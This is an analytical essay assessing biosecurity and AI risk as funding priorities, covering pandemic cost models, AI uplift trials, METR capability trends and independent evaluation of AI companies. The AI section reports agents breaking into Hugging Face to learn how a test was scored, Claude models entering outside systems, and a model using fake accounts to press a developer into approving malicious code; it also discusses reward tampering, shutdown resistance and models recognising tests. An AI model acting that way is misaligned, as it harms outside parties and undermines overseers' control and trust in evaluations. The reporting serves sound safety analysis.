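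They estimated *N* in three ways. First, they used the Oxford survey. Second, they took the chance of a pandemic caused by research and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. Third, they extrapolated from the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks.

| Basis for the risk | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, counting future generations | Cost with benefits discounted at 5% a year |
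|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Past wars and attacks | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Governments in rich countries often consider $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. Every estimate is far below that when the model counts future generations, but only the survey estimates stay far below it when the model mostly ignores them.

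The 1 per cent for *R* has the least evidence behind it. The World Bank had estimated that better health systems would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie lowered this to 1 per cent for extinction because an attacker would probably design a pathogen to overcome medical defences. The true figure might be far lower for the same reason. If it were 0.01 per cent, every cost in the table would be a hundred times as high. The highest estimate that counts future generations would then be $160,000, still below the $250,000 to $250 million they calculated for preventing smaller attacks, so their case for concentrating on the worst outcomes would still hold.

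The conclusion is more vulnerable to an error in *L*. If the total risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries, or about 6 trillion life-years instead of 10¹⁶. The survey estimates would rise to between $210 and $8,300, and those based on accidents and misuse to between $52,000 and $2.7 million. If *R* were also a hundred times too high, even the survey estimates would be about $21,000 to $830,000. The model gives some support to spending more on extreme biological risks, but it cannot show that this is better value than ordinary healthcare.

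The assessment still depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, noted that many leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology by 2100 at 1.0 to 3.3 per cent, and judged this "a bit too high". That range is at least seventy times as high as the model's estimates from research, wars and attacks. However, those estimates rely on past data, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that the estimates omit the main reason for concern, which is that biotechnology keeps getting easier to use.

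Open Philanthropy chose biosecurity before the model appeared, so it cannot have based the choice on the model. Snyder-Beattie later joined the funder and now leads its biosecurity programme, according to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*.

### What covid-19 showed

Covid-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths over five years and cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Even 30 million deaths would be less than 0.4 per cent of the world's population, roughly a tenth of the share that influenza killed in 1918. Covid passes the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, but falls far short of the higher one, a tenth of the world's population. It also showed that a disease can do enormous economic damage while killing less than 1 per cent of people.

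Measures of preparedness were poor predictors of how countries fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a comparison of 195 countries, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then suffered far more deaths per person than many countries ranked below them. Laboratories, plans and stockpiles evidently do not help much if a government uses them late or badly. This is a difficulty for funders, who can pay for a plan more easily than they can ensure that a government has the judgement to follow it.

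Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. But a year is a long time to wait for protection from a more lethal disease. If nurses, lorry drivers and power station operators stayed at home for fear of catching it, people could also begin to die from lack of food and electricity. Society would need defences that work in the first weeks, before anybody has designed a vaccine.

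Attention to pandemic preparedness faded while people were still dying of covid. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, about 0.4 per cent of what covid is estimated to have cost the United States. Congress never approved most of the money. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had expected other funders to leave most of the good opportunities unfunded, even after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The response to covid suggests that even a far larger disaster does not reliably close that funding gap.

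### Detecting an outbreak early

Most disease surveillance looks for known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as a city's wastewater, and analysts look for sequences that are unfamiliar or spreading. It could reveal a new pathogen, including one that people carry for weeks before they feel ill.

Early warning matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a warning two weeks earlier comes when there are about one-eleventh as many cases. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a grant of $3.43 million to the non-profit SecureBio for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which develops this kind of monitoring. A foundation can afford to test such a system, but a permanent network covering many countries would probably need government money.

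A warning helps only if officials believe it and can respond. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) places sequencing outside the core priorities, although the funder will still consider outstanding ideas. Protective equipment and air disinfection now come first. That order makes sense if the greatest fear is a pathogen that spreads widely even after detection.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

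A good respirator filters out most airborne particles, whatever the pathogen. The funder is particularly interested in elastomeric respirators, which have replaceable filters and a flexible facepiece that seals against the skin. Unlike disposable masks, they can last for years in storage and for months in use.

The difficulty is buying enough respirators before anybody needs them. Suppose a respirator with spare filters costs $30 and a country has 50 million workers who must leave home to keep food, water, power and hospitals running. A stockpile would cost $1.5 billion, or $100 million a year if it lasted fifteen years. A government could easily pay that, but it would take nearly all the money Coefficient Giving expects to spend on biosecurity in 2026. The funder has therefore supported ProEquip, an organisation working on stockpiles for critical workers, and wants to recruit other philanthropists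 to help pay and people to advocate for government stockpiles.

Cleaner indoor air protects even people who are not wearing respirators. If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, adding a portable filter that cleans the equivalent of four roomfuls an hour cuts the steady concentration of particles to a third. Someone in that room wearing a respirator that lets through 5 per cent of particles would breathe in about a sixtieth of the original dose. Imperfect measures can therefore work very well together. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak will shrink once defences block more than two thirds of transmission.

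People can build an air filter from a household fan and ordinary ventilation filters. Newer ways to clean the air include disinfectant vapours and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that might kill germs in occupied rooms. Showing that these methods clean the air in a test chamber is easier than showing that they keep people healthy, because people also infect one another in places without them. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals asks for better evidence and for ways to deploy equipment at short notice. Its core priorities include vapours and filters but not far-UVC or sequencing.

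### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order for researchers can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Screening is cheap compared with a vaccine programme or a stockpile, and it can stop an attack before an outbreak begins.

But if nine in ten companies screen their orders, a determined buyer will look for the tenth, so the last few companies to join may matter more than all the others. This is a strong argument for requiring screening by law. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was still looking for people to campaign for comprehensive, enforceable rules in the United States and the European Union. It also wanted researchers to find and repair weaknesses in existing systems, since nobody can measure how well screening works by counting the attacks it has prevented.

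### Whether AI helps novices

Screening and other controls work partly because misusing biology takes skill. AI might reduce the skill required, and researchers have begun to test this with people who have little or no training.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either internet access alone or internet access and leading AI models with some of their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted five harmless tasks chosen to represent skills used in making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference of one person.

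The AI group still did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

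AI helped much more with computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative performance. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

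In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the need for practical skills that nobody can get from text explained only part of the gap. They reread the conversations from the laboratory trial, focusing on a planning step that needed no practical skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials for one task, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Some of the others had followed bad advice from AI models, and newer models no longer made several of those mistakes.

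The people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory even with good ones, so 41 per cent is an optimistic estimate of what good advice would achieve. Still, the trial is no reason to feel reassured about the models of late 2026, although practical work remains a bottleneck. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported a similar pattern among professional researchers, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

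Together, the studies suggest that AI has made knowledge easier to get, but practical skill only slightly easier. They provide little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and could do more harm with better advice. Coefficient Giving now wants tests of whether AI can assist experts.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so those of people and many animals and plants might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. It might also have few natural predators.

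Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror life themselves, which makes their warning more credible.

*Moderately Skeptical of Risks of Mirror Biology* notes that the technical report behind the warning concerns mirror bacteria that feed on organic matter, not mirror viruses, which are very unlikely to be a threat because they could not use ordinary cells to replicate. It remains uncertain how well a mirror bacterium could feed and spread outside a laboratory, and nobody can safely make one to find out.

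Prevention appeals to a funder because it is cheap at this stage, when few laboratories could attempt the work and no industry depends on it. Coefficient Giving has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to agree on a response. Nobody on the funder's staff had listed this risk in 2014, so the grant is also an example of how a lasting commitment to a field can help a funder find risks it had not foreseen.

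### Who pays for biosecurity now

Coefficient Giving reports making more than 140 biosecurity grants, worth over $260 million, since it began work in the field five years before covid. It expected to give more than $100 million in 2026 alone, more than twenty times what Sloan spent in an average year. It said it wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because advances in AI and biotechnology had made the problem more urgent. The 2026 call for proposals, which closed on 11 May, covered protective equipment and clean air, technical safeguards, policy, and training people for the field.

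Governments still spend far more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cited almost $13 billion for US health security programmes in 2017. That figure covers a wider range of work than the $5.6 billion for 2012, so it does not show that spending doubled.

The US has since withdrawn some of its support. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The technology had produced some of the fastest covid vaccines, and a programme built on it could respond to many different viruses. The projects were worth about five times what Coefficient Giving plans to give in a year, so a foundation could not simply replace them.

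### Whether government money makes philanthropy pointless

Berger argued that a few million from a foundation might matter even when governments spend billions, by influencing the public budget. Open Philanthropy saw an opening in policy analysis, which had relatively little funding outside government.

The longest-running example is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which assesses US defences and recommends changes in law and policy. HSToday reported that the funder's five grants to it totalled more than $13 million, about 0.1 per cent of the $13 billion the US government spent on biosecurity in 2017. If both kinds of money would otherwise do equal good per dollar, the grants would be worthwhile if they made one year of that federal spending about 0.1 per cent more effective. That is a small improvement, although it is hard to tell which changes the government would have made without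 the commission.

The argument does not justify every grant. If a foundation pays for a vaccine study that a government agency would have funded next year, it achieves very little. Its money does the most good when it funds work that agencies neglect, such as defences against kinds of attack that have never happened.

### Whether research can spread the danger

Research into how a pathogen might become more dangerous may help people prepare for it, but it may also cause an accident or publish something an attacker can use. Gryphon Scientific estimated that an influenza virus escaping from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying that by the firm's estimate of the yearly probability that an accident in US research causes a pandemic gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Useful research could easily justify the risk at the low end of this range, but it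 would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify the risk at the high end.

Nobody knows where in that range the truth lies, so a funder has good reason to prefer work that does not add to the danger. An attacker learns almost nothing from a stockpile of respirators. Research on new threats and tests of AI need more caution. Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the ethical risks of doing so. The warning about mirror bacteria was a harder case, because scientists cannot ask their colleagues to avoid something without describing it.

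The objection is therefore a reason to choose grants carefully, and sometimes to fund oversight instead of experiments. It would justify leaving the field only if most of the useful work were dangerous, which does not seem true.

### Verdict on biosecurity

*Importance is high.* In the 2022 tournament, even the superforecasters' estimates implied a nearly 2 per cent chance that natural and engineered pathogens together would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is above Berger's 1 per cent threshold, which storms and solar geoengineering probably do not reach. The chance of extinction is much more uncertain. A funder who cares mainly about extinction has to rely on judgement about technology that is still developing, while one who cares about people alive today can cite covid as evidence of the harm pandemics do.

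*Neglectedness is moderate, and lower than in 2015.* One funder now gives more than $100 million a year, so the easiest opportunities have probably been taken. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* still describes layered defences against engineered pandemics as severely neglected. The claim comes from people recruiting for that work, but governments' failure to build large stockpiles of reusable respirators gives it some support.

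*Tractability is fairly good.* Respirators, filters and order screening rely on known technology, and most would help against several kinds of outbreak. The hardest part is persuading governments to buy equipment for a disaster that may not come for decades, then to use it promptly. The response to Covid gives little reason for confidence that they will do either.

*Biosecurity has become more urgent since 2015.* The natural risk changes slowly, but the laboratory trial's findings about AI were partly out of date within about a year. Stockpiles take years to build, and scientists will find it easier to agree not to make mirror bacteria while nobody is close to making them. A funder who waits for clear proof that AI has made attacks easier may have too little time to prepare.

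## Assessing risks from artificial intelligence

Open Philanthropy could study centuries of epidemics when it took up biosecurity, but it had no comparable record for AI. Nobody had built the systems it was worried about, and most of the people who knew the field best did not seem worried. AI was therefore the more speculative of its two focus areas, and the evidence about it has since changed more than the evidence about biosecurity.

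### Three routes to catastrophe

The first route is misalignment. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding results they can measure, and a capable system may find ways to earn the reward without doing the job. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 case for the cause, Karnofsky gave the example of a program that learns Atari games by maximising its score. A far more capable program with access to the outside world could alter the sensor that reports the score, then try to stop anyone from shutting it down. It might pass every test beforehand, because it could do this only once it had enough knowledge and access.

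People could misuse AI even if it works as intended. AI could speed up the development of other powerful technologies, and a dictator or terrorist group might get hold of the results. For example, AI could help develop biological weapons, so this risk overlaps with biosecurity.

AI could also destabilise relations between states. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may skip safety tests to keep up, or attack before the lead becomes permanent. Either could happen even if the AI systems work perfectly, and even if the expected lead is not real.

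A funder has to weigh these routes separately because a grant aimed at one can increase the risk from another. For instance, secrecy about advanced models may keep terrorists from getting them, but it also makes it harder for governments to check what their rivals are building.

Karnofsky gave less priority to job losses and inequality. He expected them to develop gradually, to receive more attention from others and to be less likely to cause a global catastrophe.

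### Why Berger and Karnofsky disagreed in 2014

In June 2014 Berger listed AI third among his leading candidates but was not confident that it belonged there. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to see the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. Many wanted to prepare for accidents in crucial systems and for crime, but Berger did not regard those as global catastrophes.

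He was inclined to defer to the majority, but he kept the cause under consideration because he had not seen credible researchers give a rigorous public explanation of why they were unworried. He thought it might be useful for a funder to pay for such an assessment, even if it concluded that the researchers were right.

Karnofsky added a dissenting note to the same post. He agreed that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful preparation to do yet, but he thought the stakes justified the work even at low odds of success. He wanted to know why so few people were doing it. They might have had good reason to believe that nobody needed to act yet, but he guessed that they were neglecting something that might help.

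The disagreement was largely about how much weight to give the experts' lack of concern. A majority view deserves a good deal of deference, but much less if the people who hold it have never studied the question. By the time Karnofsky wrote his 2016 case, his team had spoken to 25 AI researchers, most of whom did not seem to have spent much time on the question. That supports his guess about why the field was so small, though it doesn't show that the danger was real.

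### The 2015 conference and Musk's $10 million

Open Philanthropy had started asking mainstream computer scientists about the arguments in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. It paused these conversations when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject. Two people attended on the funder's behalf.

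An open letter followed the conference. The funder took it as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of experts believed AI carried real risks and that useful research could begin, which answered much of Berger's objection. However, signing a letter in favour of research is easy, and a signature gives little indication of how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is.

Elon Musk then committed $10 million, which the institute would pass on to researchers. In June 2014, Berger had known of no global catastrophic risk that received as much as $10 million a year from philanthropy, apart from climate change and nuclear weapons. Within weeks, the conference had therefore made the cause look both more credible and more crowded. Open Philanthropy now called AI highly important but could not tell how many good opportunities Musk's money would leave unfunded. It kept AI in the second tier, with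 solar geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

The crowding turned out to be less serious than it looked. Musk's $10 million paid for a three-year programme, or about $3.3 million a year. Many strong academics applied, and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the grants. Musk then turned his attention and significant funding to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit research company. A funder who had treated the $10 million as permanent would have stayed out of a field that was about to lose its largest private donor.

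### The case Karnofsky made in 2016

In his plans for 2016, Karnofsky wrote that AI risk stood out "unusually strongly" on importance, neglectedness and tractability. He committed staff time before money. Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, would work only on AI, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each give it a significant share of their time, leaving them less time to study other causes.

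The argument for importance concerned "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent.

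He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. But a risk can meet Berger's threshold of 1 per cent over 50 to 100 years without being very likely. If transformative AI had only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in that time, a 1-in-10 chance of its arrival ending in catastrophe would meet the threshold. With a 50 per cent chance of arrival, 1 in 50 would be enough.

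Karnofsky considered 20 years a short time for philanthropy, which often produces results only after decades of supporting institutions and people. If he had seen no real chance of transformative AI by 2036, he would still have made AI a focus area, but with a lower priority.

*Neglectedness* was the easiest point to defend. AI research was large and growing, but only a few organisations, most of them connected to effective altruism, worked mainly on its most serious risks. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder supporting work on these risks on Musk's scale.

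Tractability had long been his main doubt. He worried that AI might change so much before it became dangerous that research done in 2016 would be useless. He changed his mind for two reasons. The objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives early, which is also when preparation matters most. He had also learned of specific problems to work on from conversations with researchers, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward. Even if the research proved useless, the money would still have helped train people who could work on the problem later.

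That reasoning was sound for a first commitment, but the support for it was less independent than it appeared. Karnofsky's team requested conversations with 35 researchers and had 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky also worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views.

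### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models.

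The trend has held up better under scrutiny than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

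The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The table gives Naam's figures and one from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, best public models | 50% | Up to 27 hours |
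| Estimate for leading models extrapolated from METR's chart | 80% | 26.7 hours |
| Research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| Work inside OpenAI | 80% | About 12 minutes |
| Work inside Google | 80% | About 9 minutes |

Naam compared the second row with the last two and found ratios of 133 to 1 for OpenAI and 177 to 1 for Google. These ratios exaggerate the gap because the second row is an extrapolation. When he matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. At a success rate of roughly 50%, METR's figure is about nine times OpenAI's. If AI improved as fast at office work as at METR's tasks, it would close a ninefold gap in less than a year. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that rate between June and October, though five months is a short period. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March.

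AI also remains weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, and think this will determine how soon AI changes the world. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. If they are right, a funder has more time and should use more of it to help institutions cope.

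Their argument applies least to AI companies, which can change how they work faster than a hospital or a court. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company will have AI systems for research that it would choose over the best human team working without AI. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so this precise forecast depends on an uncertain figure.

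Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, one model had reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, is close to her original prediction.

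### AI agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

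This resembles the danger Karnofsky described a decade earlier, in which a system pursues the measure of success instead of doing its task. Some sceptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament doubted that a hostile AI would bother to harm people. The agents showed no sign of hostility, but they attacked an outside organisation for a trivial reason, so a system may do damage without a grand motive. The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat a determined human response.

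Anthropic's models have also acted outside their test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model called Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

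The companies had removed some safeguards in these tests, as is normal when measuring what a model can do, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. A model that believes it is in a simulation is less blameworthy than one that knows it is attacking someone, but for a funder the mistaken belief is itself a problem, because a capable agent acting on it could do the same harm.

### Why METR called the risk low

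In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

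An assessment that models are safe because they are limited will soon go out of date if their time horizon grows tenfold a year. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger that AI will speed up its own development. It again concluded that the catastrophic risk was low, but that models had plausibly passed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

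### Whether alignment training carries over

A developer cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that it sometimes does. When they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI, and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, also helped.

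They also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. Test scores improved, but the models did no better in separate audits. A company that relied on the test alone would have thought it had solved the problem.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can carry over when it teaches reasons, which is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens in practice. Together they make a good case that the problem is open to research, but they don't show that anyone has solved it.

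Success is also hard to measure. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Better training might explain it, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested. A funder of alignment research needs to know which, because under the second explanation the research would have improved the scores without reducing the danger.

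### Who pays for AI safety

In 2015 a single gift of $10 million could change how crowded the field looked. Coefficient Giving now gives far more and is expanding quickly, but the largest new sums come from fortunes made in AI:

- **The OpenAI Foundation**, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience". If a tenth went to resilience, that would be $2.5 billion.
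- **Anthropic** has contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports. The stake is worth $5 billion for every $100 billion of the company's value.
- **Anthropic's founders** have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company's recent stock market listing makes it easier to turn shares into grants.

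None of these donors has to spend the money on preventing catastrophes, and their shares could lose value before they give the money away. A funder should count only grants already made and treat any future giving as a forecast.

Governments also pay for some of the work. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year in 2025, more than twice what Open Philanthropy hoped to spend on biosecurity and farm animal welfare combined in 2016.

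Company spending on AI safety is the hardest to count because the same work often makes a model both safer and easier to sell. It could easily exceed all other spending on AI safety. Mowshowitz's post mentions Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spending a thousandth of that on safety would come to $500 million. The companies also have the models, the records and many of the best researchers. No charity could have scanned about 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic did after its first search for incidents missed one.

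### What independent money can do

As in biosecurity, where the government is the larger spender, a foundation's small share of the total matters only if it pays for something the larger spender would not do. There is some evidence that independent evaluation meets this test. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the incident it had missed. The company also had an obvious interest in how people interpreted the break-ins, so an outside group can be less forgiving in judging them. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic said the break-ins were mostly the result of a configuration error and did not show that Claude had misaligned goals.

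Outsiders still depend on the company's permission. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. In November it let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible.

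Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thought these ties would disqualify those staff under the rules for financial auditors.

The criticism is right that evaluators lack authority, which only a government can supply, but their checks can still be useful. METR published conclusions that were unflattering to Anthropic, and the public would know less without them. A foundation could support several evaluators with different loyalties, train people whom a future regulator could hire, and pay for legal work on rules that would give evaluators a right of access. AI companies have little reason to fund their harshest critics, and even a well-meaning company will find it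 hard to pay for research that might stop it from releasing its best product.

### Speeding up what the funder fears

Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field through exaggerated press coverage, premature regulation and research that alienated leading scientists. He did not list making dangerous AI arrive sooner among these harms.

A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky joined the company's board. OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion, so the grant added about 3 per cent, and the money probably did little to speed up research. But support from a respected safety funder may have made it easier for OpenAI to recruit people who worried about AI. Nobody can measure that effect,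 and it could have been larger than the effect of the money.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022, and its rivals then hurried to catch up. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Helen Toner, who had helped lead Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, joined it. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not enforce its decision against the opposition of employees and investors.

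A funder that buys influence over a company building powerful AI takes a risk, because the money will certainly help the company but the influence may fail when it matters. The same concern applies, less strongly, to safety research that makes models more useful and to training programmes whose graduates go on to build them. Evaluation and work on access rules raise less concern because they give a company much less to sell.

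### Financial ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

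None of this shows that anybody made a dishonest decision. In 2016, Karnofsky thought his organisation was well placed to avoid mistakes partly because of its close ties to researchers, and a funder without such ties would have struggled to understand the field. But several safeguards now depend on people who know, employ or have invested in one another. A grantee who hopes for money from Anthropic's donors may hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if no donor would object.

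Investments in AI tend to gain value when AI advances quickly, which is when a safety funder most needs money. A donor could keep that advantage while reducing the conflict of interest by holding a broad range of technology shares and letting people with no stake choose the grants. Disclosure alone does less because it leaves the conflict in place.

### Importance, neglectedness, tractability and urgency in 2026

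AI is probably the most important of the four risks. Even the tournament's superforecasters, who were sceptical, gave it about a 2 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is twice Berger's threshold. They had also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The incidents of 2026 make misalignment harder to dismiss, but they don't show how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and expert estimates still differ too widely to settle that.

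The field as a whole is no longer highly neglected. Donations to general alignment research now come on top of company budgets and billions of dollars in pledged shares. Independent evaluation, legal rights of access and preparations outside the AI industry still seem underfunded, particularly by donors with no stake in the companies.

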